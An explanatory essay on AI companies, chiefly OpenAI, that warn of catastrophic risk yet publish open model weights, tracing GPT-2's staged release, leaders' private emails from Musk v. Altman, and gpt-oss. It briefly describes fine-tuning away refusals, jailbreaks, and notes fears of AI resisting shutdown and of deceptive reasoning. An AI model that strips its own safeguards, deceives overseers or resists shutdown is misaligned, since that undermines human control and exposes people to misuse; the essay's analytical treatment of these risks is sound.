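# Open-weight releases by AI developers that publicly warn of catastrophic risk

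## What publishing model weights means and what it could show about belief

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In August 2025 his company released two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download, and it cannot get them back. Altman is one of several AI company leaders who have warned of catastrophic risk, meaning mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by AI, while their companies give models away.

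Developers that warn of catastrophic risk and still publish their models' weights may not mean what they say. Whether that is true depends on what a company gives away when it publishes a model and on exactly what its leader had warned about.

### What a developer gives up

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers inside it, usually billions of them. In training, the developer feeds the model text and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the model's predictions. The weights store what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

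An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. Journalists often call these models "open source," though a developer can publish the weights while keeping the training data and code private. Closed models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, stay on computers the developer controls. Outsiders can send them text and get text back, but can't download the weights. Either kind can be a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time.

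Whoever holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model, and most of it is harmless. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* mentions hospitals among the organisations that can download and adapt open models. But developers also use training to teach a model to refuse requests such as help with a weapon. Those refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so further training can remove them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI paper by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), points out that people have already put "uncensored" versions of many open models online. An attacker with more skill and money could go further and train a model in a dangerous subject such as biology. The paper adds that fine-tuning a model for ordinary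 science or security work can do the same by accident.

Developers who publish a model's weights give up controls that they keep over a closed model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a closed model with unusually strong hacking abilities, in September 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes automated monitoring whenever outside users have the model operate tools, and stricter refusals for users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. Users of closed models still find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals. But the developer can then close the account and retrain the model, and every other user gets the repaired version.

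A downloaded model runs on somebody else's computer and does not have to send anything back to the developer, who has no account to ban. A later safety fix reaches only those who choose to install it, and taking down the download page does not remove existing copies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that once the models are released, determined attackers could remove the refusals or train the models for harm, and OpenAI could neither add protections nor revoke access. In a July 2026 post published by Anthropic, a rival developer, its chief executive Dario Amodei gave much the same reasons for thinking that open models may carry more risk than closed ones.

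Nobody else can easily monitor open models either. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying open models running outside the big AI platforms, and found thousands of them. The researchers warned in Aaj News' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* that criminals could take over the computers running these models and use them to produce phishing messages or disinformation. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that oversight of open models depends largely on users being honest about what they do, which malicious users will not be.

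### How dangerous, and compared with what

Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, but it does harm only if the model is dangerous. A developer that takes its own warnings seriously therefore needs a way to tell which models are dangerous. OpenAI's published method is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It focuses on severe harms, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

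The framework sets two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. In biology, that means giving a novice meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. A model reaches Critical when it opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to change the framework as a result.

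Published weights do not fit easily into this framework. It gives three ways to show that malicious users cannot do severe harm with a High model: the model reliably refuses, monitors catch the misuse in time, or only trustworthy people get access. Once the weights are public, users can fine-tune the model to stop refusing, and the developer can no longer monitor use or choose who gets access. The framework does not ban publishing a High model, but it is hard to see what safeguards such a release could rely on. In practice an open release has to score below High, and OpenAI says that testers should fine-tune a model before scoring it if the company means to release the weights.

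A second way to judge a release is by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, whatever else is available. In an invented example, 1,000 amateurs each try to make a known biological weapon. One succeeds with the tools of 2021, five with the open models already online, and six with a newly published model. The new model's absolute risk here is the five extra successes compared with 2021, and its marginal risk is the one extra success compared with the existing open models.

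The choice between these measures matters because if five developers in turn each add one success, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total rises from one to six. Wallace and colleagues looked at both measures, but gave marginal harm more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company cannot usefully intervene after publication. Their reasoning seems to be that any risk a release adds is permanent.

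OpenAI also applies marginal reasoning in its framework. It may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than that developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause.

### The two warnings of 2023

The warnings that people most often hold against AI leaders come from two short texts. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the sentence Altman signed, followed in May and called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority.

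Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-model company Stability AI, signed the pause letter, Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune. Altman did not, complaining that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune (2023), which also counted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the leaders who had not signed the letter but now signed the extinction statement. Amodei and Mostaque signed the statement too, along with two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu. The Center for AI Safety's list of leading signatories includes neither Musk nor Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. It includes Chinese academics, among them Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, but no head of a Chinese model developer. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that Yann LeCun, then Meta's best-known AI scientist, did not sign the statement.

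Neither text calls for keeping weights private. The letter comes closest by calling for systems to track model leaks, but it explicitly does not call for a pause on AI development in general. The statement gives no probability or date, so someone who put the chance of extinction at two per cent, decades away, could sign it in good faith, as could someone who expected disaster within five years. The signers also acted as individuals, while releasing a model is a company's decision. Babuschkin and Wu's signatures on the extinction statement are therefore weak evidence of what Musk, who had the final word at xAI, believed.

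### Five explanations for a release

If a leader who has given such a warning then publishes weights, there are at least five possible explanations, and they imply different things about what else the leader and the company will do.

The bluntest explanation is that the leader never believed the danger was real, and warned of it for publicity, for standing with regulators or to slow a competitor down. Such suspicions are as old as the warnings. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), a legal scholar called Musk's signature on the pause letter hypocritical, given the conduct of his car company Tesla, though hypocrisy doesn't imply disbelief, since people can fail to act on things they believe. If the leader doesn't believe the warnings, the company should sacrifice safety whenever it conflicts with other interests. Testing would be thin, or would never stop a release. The company would name no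 level of capability at which it would stop publishing weights, or would move the level once a model reached it. The leader would give warnings only when they were useful, and any private messages that became public would not match the speeches.

A developer that warns of catastrophe may still publish weights because its warning concerns later, stronger models. The pause letter covers only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the High and Critical levels rest on the same idea. Amodei, whose own warnings are among the strongest, calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good in his Anthropic post. A leader who thinks this way should test each model against a threshold fixed in advance, publish the weaker ones and hold back the strongest. The main test of this belief comes when the company's improving models cross the threshold, because the company should then stop publishing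 them even if customers complain.

A developer may also think that releasing one more model changes little because people can already download something just as good. The speed at which open models improve strengthens this marginal-risk argument. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, estimates that they catch up with closed systems in only a few months. A company acting on this reasoning would compare its model with existing ones before release, follow the open frontier rather than lead it, and hold back whenever it was well ahead. The view that only later models are dangerous also supports publishing a weak model that others have matched, but it sets a fixed threshold for danger. That threshold would block a dangerous model even if equivalents were already available, whereas the marginal-risk argument would allow it. The threshold would also allow a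 harmless model far ahead of every open rival, which the marginal-risk argument could not justify.

A leader may believe the risk is real but give more weight to competition or politics. Max Tegmark, who organised the pause letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and so had not stopped. This is a better explanation for building powerful models than for releasing their weights, since a company can also compete with a closed product. Openness must bring some further gain, such as winning developers from a free rival or pleasing a government that wants its own country's models widely used. Governments can also oppose openness, and CSET notes that open models may help adversaries of the United States keep pace. If competition or politics explains the releases, they should follow rivals' launches and shifts in official policy. The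 leader should also keep saying that the danger is real, ask for rules that bind everyone, and obey them when they come. Lobbying against such rules would make it less likely that the leader is competing reluctantly.

Finally, the leader may believe that openness makes catastrophe less likely. If the leader fears that a few companies or governments will control very powerful AI, releasing weights is a precaution. NTIA, a US government agency, said in a 2024 report that the benefits of open models include taking market control away from a few large developers and letting less wealthy groups take part in AI research. Amodei disputes the safety argument because he doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he says a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence takes years. A leader who believes openness reduces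 the risk can be expected to argue for openness before doing so becomes convenient, help outside researchers study the models, and keep publishing when it loses money. Such a leader would also need to explain any decision to keep the company's best model closed.

A single release can fit all five explanations. For example, an executive who praises openness might publish a modest model during a price war, after rivals have already matched it. Disbelief would explain that release, but so would each of the other four. How strongly the release indicates disbelief therefore depends on how much more probable it is under disbelief than under the others. The company's conduct becomes more informative when its next model is dangerous, well ahead of anything people can download, or worth far more money if kept closed.

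## GPT-2 and OpenAI's move to closed models, 2019 to 2024

OpenAI first held back a language model, GPT-2, in February 2019, four years before Altman signed the extinction statement. It released the full model nine months later, then withheld the weights of its stronger language models until 2025. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission. A jury sided with OpenAI in 2026, as KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial reported. The case made many of OpenAI leaders' emails and texts public, so readers can now check the company's public explanations against what its leaders wrote privately.

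### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 could continue a passage for a page or more by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI estimated that about half of its samples on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable. The model sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

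OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and released a much smaller version for researchers to try. It withheld the full version's weights, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

OpenAI did not suggest in the announcement that GPT-2 could cause mass deaths or escape human control, and fake text would have fallen far short of the severe harms that its *Preparedness Framework* later covered. The decision is therefore poor evidence about whether OpenAI's leaders believed in catastrophic risk, but it does show that they would hold a model back over a much smaller danger that they were unsure about. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the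 right decision today". Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, co-wrote the announcement.

OpenAI knew that other researchers could build something similar. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May 2019 it replaced its refusal with a plan for staged release. It would publish successively larger versions and study the effects of each before publishing the next. The sizes below are OpenAI's later figures; it first gave the three smaller ones as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.

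| 2019 | Largest version anyone could download | What else OpenAI shared |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes; the two larger models, with selected partners only |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months; a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

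When deciding on the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how much demand harmless uses had, how people were already using the small version, and how soon others would publish something comparable. It judged that many groups could already train a model as good as the May version, an early case of marginal-risk reasoning. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

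Outside partners studied how people might misuse the larger models. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University found that 72 per cent of readers in one group judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped choose the GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

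OpenAI published the full model on 5 November. Other groups had released larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its plan because it wanted to give future developers a complete example of a staged release. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) shows the tone of some of the coverage.

OpenAI was also more inclined to publish the full model because people found its text only slightly more credible than the August model's, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. But the August model was available only because OpenAI had released it. The full model's gain over the May model, which scored 6.07, was more than four times as large. A developer that releases models in small steps and compares each one with the last can find every step acceptable, much as five developers can each add a small marginal risk. Comparing the models this way probably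 made little difference for GPT-2, since other groups had published larger models anyway.

### The charge of publicity-seeking

Some AI researchers dismissed the episode as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Others had narrower complaints. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate who had built an open copy of GPT-2, objected that secrecy slowed countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for detecting the text they generated. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release did little good for a model so easy to replicate, though it might set a useful precedent.

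Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, also defended the decision as a precedent. He argued that if researchers ever built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work, they would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research. None existed, he said, so OpenAI had to create some.

The timing gives some support to the suspicion that the announcement was a stunt. In March 2019, a month later, OpenAI unveiled a new for-profit structure, according to an exhibit in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). A company about to seek investors can benefit from the attention it gets for calling a model too dangerous to publish. But OpenAI also followed up for nine months and published unwelcome findings from outside partners, neither of which a stunt required. Other developers, who gained nothing from OpenAI's publicity,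 also took the worry seriously. The Allen Institute and the University of Washington withheld the large versions of their own model, Grover, and the start-up Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model.

Cohen's and Huyen's objections are better, but they concern whether withholding GPT-2 worked, and a precaution can be sincere even if it turns out to be useless. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some researchers still recommended staged release four years later. Withholding GPT-2 also protected no sales, because OpenAI was not selling it, though the company did have a product to protect with GPT-2's successors.

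### From the Charter to GPT-4

In April 2018, before GPT-2, OpenAI wrote in its Charter, a statement of principles, that it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". OpenAI quoted this line when it withheld GPT-2, and said that decision might be the start of this reduction.

The Charter cites only safety and security as reasons for publishing less, but people close to OpenAI were already discussing a commercial one. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left for Musk's car company Tesla, sent Musk his thoughts on the lab's prospects against Google. He wrote that a lab that could not seriously compete but kept publishing might be "helping them out 'for free'", since Google could easily copy any advance. Musk forwarded this to two other co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg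 Brockman, and told them Karpathy was right, according to The Verge. Karpathy no longer worked at OpenAI and Musk left its board that February, so the exchange does not prove that OpenAI concealed a motive when it wrote the Charter. Still, two of OpenAI's leaders had received the competitive argument about two months before the company published the Charter.

By 2020 Altman himself was making the commercial case in private. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, without publishing the weights, and gave its investor Microsoft an exclusive licence. When Musk complained in public that this seemed "the opposite of open", Altman texted him that OpenAI could not hope to match Google's DeepMind "without many billions of dollars", and that getting the money from Microsoft involved the least compromise. OpenAI (2024) traces this need for money to early 2017, when its leaders began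 calculating how much computing power AGI might take. A company that depends on selling access to its models has a reason to keep the weights private even if it thinks the models are harmless, though this does not show that OpenAI's leaders had stopped caring about safety.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also kept secret the model's size, training data and training method. It cited competition and safety as its reasons in the accompanying technical report. Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in an interview that month that the company had been wrong to share its work so openly, because AI would eventually become too powerful for open release to make sense. He also said that competition was the more important reason for the secrecy for the moment.

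Musk rejected the safety reason and argued in his lawsuit that OpenAI kept GPT-4 secret for commercial purposes, as The Decoder reported. He had a point about OpenAI's secrecy over how it built GPT-4, because keeping the weights private is enough to stop outsiders from training away a model's refusals. Hiding the method protects OpenAI's lead by making it harder for other developers to build an equivalent. But it also slows the spread of powerful models, so a safety-minded company with no interest in profit might have done the same.

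### What OpenAI's leaders told each other

In October 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman proposed to Musk that the new lab should have a safety board to act as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. In November he suggested bylaws under which nobody could release technology that might endanger humanity without the board's consent. Musk wrote that month that if he really believed AI was potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat, then action should follow belief". These private emails, which The Verge lists among the trial exhibits, match what both men were telling the public. One reason to discount Altman's emails is that he was asking Musk for money, and Musk was known for his fear of AI.

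In January 2016, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind wrote to Musk to complain that Musk, Altman and others were "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI", which Hassabis called "actually very dangerous". He linked to a blog post making the same argument. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman.

Sutskever conceded in his answer that if AI improved very suddenly and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, as in the blog post's scenario, a lab that published everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enormous amounts of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy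 for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

OpenAI and its critics have drawn opposite conclusions from this email. In a post answering Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI cited it as evidence that Musk had always known the mission did not require publishing AGI, and ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* quoted those words and concluded that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. Both readings are partly right, because Sutskever had a safety reason for closing later and a hiring reason for staying open in the meantime.

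The email is evidence against the idea that OpenAI's leaders invented the danger for effect. Sutskever was writing to three colleagues, and he used the danger to argue for a policy that would make the lab less popular with researchers. If the founders misled anyone at this stage, it was about how long the openness would last. The email is weaker evidence of what Altman believed, since he only received it.

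In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, Altman said he wanted OpenAI to create and release a language model with about GPT-3's abilities that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability [AI] or someone else does". He thought the release would help discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models, and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) published a passage from the email in July 2026 and described it as evidence exposed in Musk v. Altman. The Verge's list of exhibits, which runs to 1 May, does not include it.

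A start-up that hopes to make its name with a model like GPT-3 might have little to show investors once a better-known company gives one away. OpenAI could do this with little loss because it had a much better model in reserve. In *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, the journalist Alex Heath (2026) quotes a deposition in which the former board member Helen Toner recalled that the board saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022.

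Other leaders had similar views. Heath also quotes texts from the same year in which Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and was not going far enough "to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, another senior executive, wanted as many developers as possible to have OpenAI's technology, partly to keep the company's lead and reduce competition. But she objected to rushing out a model within a couple of weeks just because Stability was about to publish a similar one. By the following March, Sutskever was saying publicly that open release was unwise. His two positions are compatible if he thought only much stronger models would be dangerous, or he may have changed his mind.

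Of the possible explanations for an open release, competition best fits Altman's 2022 email. The marginal-risk argument, that a release adds little danger once others have published similar models, fits badly because Altman wanted to publish first. Nothing in the email suggests he thought openness made the world safer. The email is also weak evidence that he doubted AI's catastrophic risk, since someone who expected that risk to come later could consistently release a model comparable to GPT-3, which was already two years old.

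Altman may have wanted fewer rivals for the sake of safety, but he does not make that argument in the published passage, where he talks about rivals and their funding and never mentions risk. OpenAI's leaders had long treated limiting competition and improving safety as connected aims. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", and OpenAI warned in its Charter of a race that would leave no time for precautions. The argument is hard to test, and very convenient for the company, because people who believe that their own company is the most responsible one can regard almost anything that hurts a competitor as a safety measure.

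The email also shows that Altman expected an open model to help OpenAI commercially, contrary to the common assumption that companies close their models for profit and open them at their own expense. A company with a much stronger private model can release an outdated one to weaken competitors while giving up little, so outsiders cannot treat the release as proof of either generosity or recklessness.

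OpenAI did not carry out the plan. It released ChatGPT, which was closed, two months after Altman's email, and published no open-weight language model in 2022, 2023 or 2024. Negotiations with Microsoft may help explain why. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, Microsoft wanted to see $100 million in revenue before committing another $10 billion, and a free model that ran on home computers might have taken paying customers away. OpenAI also removed the "open source" mission from its certificate of incorporation in 2022, KTVU reported from the trial. The company was still closed in early 2025, when Altman said it had been on the "wrong side of history", Tangermann reported in *Sam Altman Regrets Ditching Open Source*. OpenAI published gpt-oss that August, almost three years after Altman told the board he wanted an open model soon.

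## Why OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025

Altman was warning about AI before OpenAI existed. In a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought it might wipe people out without malice, because it could use their resources for some other goal. He would not say whether such a machine was ten years away or a hundred. Altman had no AI product to advertise at the time, though a reputation for worrying about AI may have helped when he approached Musk about a new lab later that year.

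In February 2023, Sam Altman promised in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the company would operate "as if these risks are existential". The post lists open-sourcing models as one way to get more people using AI, which he expected to improve research and decentralise power. He added that OpenAI would change its plans if the dangers of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits. That July, five weeks after Altman signed the extinction statement, OpenAI warned in *Introducing Superalignment* that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could lead to human extinction and could arrive within the decade. The company admitted that it had no way to control such a system.

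These warnings were about AI that nobody had built, but by mid-2025 OpenAI was also warning about its own next products. On 18 June, the company wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach the High level in biology. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, expected this of some successors to o3, one of its strongest models at the time. He told Axios, in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), that he was more worried about people copying threats that experts already understood than about entirely new ones.

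A month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate other software for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High as a precaution. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that OpenAI had never treated a launch as High before.

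On 22 July, two weeks before the gpt-oss release, Altman spoke at a banking conference in Washington, where an audience member asked what kept him up at night. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he described three fears. The first was that an enemy of the United States might get superintelligence first and use it to design a bioweapon or attack the power grid before anyone else had a system strong enough to defend against it. He was less worried that AI would resist being turned off, though he called that a grave concern too. The third was that people would gradually hand over their decisions to systems they could not understand. He also said that existing models' biological and hacking abilities were becoming significant, and complained that "the world is not taking us seriously".

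This answer is harder to reconcile with an open release than the 2015 post is. Someone who mainly fears a future machine with its own goals can publish a modest model without much worry. But misuse is the danger that open weights increase most directly, and Altman was now worried about what existing models could do. He needed some reason to think that gpt-oss was too weak to be dangerous or would add little to what people could already download.

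### From DeepSeek's R1 to the release

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 attracted attention for performing well at a reportedly low cost. On 31 January, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, a user asked Altman whether OpenAI would release weights too. In a reply quoted by Willison (2025), Altman said that the company was discussing it and that he personally thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history, but that some colleagues disagreed and it was not the company's highest priority. In the same session he praised R1 and predicted that OpenAI would have less of a lead than in previous years, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025).

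In February Altman suggested making an open model that was either about as good as o3-mini, a small closed reasoning model, or designed for phones. *OpenAI delays open-weight model as Chinese rivals close in* (Lin and Wu, 2025) reported that 53.9 per cent of voters in a poll on X chose the stronger model.

Altman announced on 31 March that OpenAI would publish a reasoning model in the coming months. *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (Singh, 2025) reports that the company had not settled the details and planned to meet developers in San Francisco, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region to hear what they wanted.

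OpenAI first aimed to release gpt-oss in June. Altman then delayed it by at least a month because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", as Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025) reported. He did not mention safety. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he delayed it again without giving a new date. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him as saying that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas" because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, who led the research, called the model phenomenal but said OpenAI had high standards for an open release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). "This one can't be deprecated," he wrote, meaning OpenAI could not retire it as it retires old versions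 of ChatGPT.

The release came 25 days later, on 5 August.

### What OpenAI gave away

gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion. Both split much of their work among small subnetworks called experts and use only a few at a time, which reduces the computation needed to run them. The larger model uses about 5 billion of its parameters for each word or piece of a word. It fits on a single high-end graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. OpenAI released both under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them.

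OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) compares the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with o4-mini, a small closed reasoning model that the company was then selling. On OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b matched or beat o4-mini at competitive programming, general problem solving and using software tools, and beat it at competition mathematics and health questions. The smaller model roughly matched o3-mini. An outside summary, *gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open-weights models since GPT-2*, ranks the family slightly lower, ahead of o3-mini but behind o4-mini and o3.

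OpenAI had stronger models than gpt-oss, and it launched GPT-5 two days after the gpt-oss release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, succeeded o3, and a "mini" version succeeded o4-mini. The best gpt-oss model was about as good as o4-mini, the smaller model in the generation OpenAI was about to replace.

| Model | Released in 2025 | Weights | OpenAI's rating in biology and chemistry |
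|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April | Closed | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July | Closed | Treated as High |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August | Open | Below High |
| gpt-5-thinking | 7 August | Closed | Treated as High |

Along with the weights, OpenAI published code for running the models and some example tools, but it kept the training data secret. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reported on launch day that the designs and methods behind the company's most advanced models also remained private. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote on X that OpenAI had built gpt-oss from publicly known architectural parts so that it could release something useful without exposing its trade secrets. OpenAI says it trained the models with its most advanced techniques. Both could be true, because downloading the weights doesn't give people the training methods.

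### OpenAI's reasons and the pressures on it

OpenAI gave its reasons for the release in a second launch-day post, *Open weights and AI for all* (2025). It wanted AI to be widely available, including to small organisations and poorer countries that could not afford closed models, and "not concentrated in the hands of the few". Governments and institutions that are not allowed to send their data abroad or to somebody else's cloud could run the models on their own machines.

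The post also gives political reasons for the release. OpenAI calls AI models a form of soft power and hopes that free American models will lead undecided countries to build on "democratic" rather than autocratic AI. The company says the release fits the White House's AI Action Plan, which endorsed open-weight models in July.

OpenAI also released the models because it hoped they would speed up other people's safety research, according to its technical announcement. It offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems. It had avoided training the models to make their written reasoning look acceptable, because researchers who check that reasoning for signs of deception need it to be candid.

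Neither post names DeepSeek or any other rival. The claim that OpenAI was responding to competition comes mostly from reporters and the people they interviewed. OpenAI told journalists that it was offering what users wanted, but Goldman called the release "clearly a strategic response" to growing open-source competition, and noted that the company had declined to publish scores comparing gpt-oss with Chinese models. The Star's *OpenAI releases free, downloadable models in competition catch-up* (2025) also described the models as a challenge to American and Chinese rivals, and mentioned pressure on OpenAI to honour its origins as a nonprofit. Lin and Wu pointed out that OpenAI publicly committed to an open model only after DeepSeek's emergence. But Altman had told his board in 2022 that he wanted one, so R1 explains the timing better than it explains why OpenAI wanted to release an open model.

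Both OpenAI and press reports cite developer demand as a reason for the release. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that start-ups and developers wanted to adapt models to special tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, reported similar views from outsiders. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the data company Databricks, cited a bank that will not let customer data leave its systems and a factory whose machines have no internet connection. OpenAI had nothing to offer such customers, who could get open models from Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Rao doubted that the March announcement was mainly a reaction to DeepSeek and thought OpenAI also had to compete with Meta, then the leading Western publisher of open models. On the day of the announcement, Altman mocked Meta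 for a licence that restricts services with more than 700 million monthly users.

The government's support probably mattered less than OpenAI's post suggests. Altman announced the model in March, four months before the Action Plan came out, so the plan can't have prompted the decision. OpenAI had also argued for both open and closed models in its submission to the White House that March, so it was partly citing a policy it had lobbied for.

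OpenAI's position on foreign use had also changed. Goldman reports that one reason OpenAI had previously given for not publishing model weights was that Chinese firms might use its technology to improve their own models. By August, OpenAI was presenting wide adoption abroad as a reason to publish, although Chinese firms could also download gpt-oss. The two positions are compatible if gpt-oss revealed little that would help those firms improve their models.

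OpenAI still said that openness could be dangerous. On the day of the March announcement, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called for a balance between open and closed models and said that closed ones had safeguards that prevent misuse. "They're definitely talking out of both sides," Rao told Goldman. But a company that thought only weak models were safe to publish would also have to argue for releasing some models and warn against releasing others.

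### What the decision suggests about belief

OpenAI's warnings in the summer of 2025 are weak evidence that its leaders believed the danger was real. They were warning that the company's next models might help amateurs make biological weapons while preparing to publish a model that nobody could recall. If they thought the danger was only a useful story, keeping quiet would have been easier. But a warning that a product is frighteningly powerful also advertises it, and Altman's audience at the Federal Reserve was full of bankers, whose industry included some of OpenAI's biggest early customers.

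The July delay is also modest evidence of sincerity. Altman gave the reason one would expect from someone who took irreversible risks seriously, and he postponed a launch that developers and competitors were watching. But the delay was short, at 25 days, and OpenAI had already delayed the model once for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI also had a reputational reason for caution, since it could not withdraw a disappointing model after release. The delay would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had shown what the extra tests changed.

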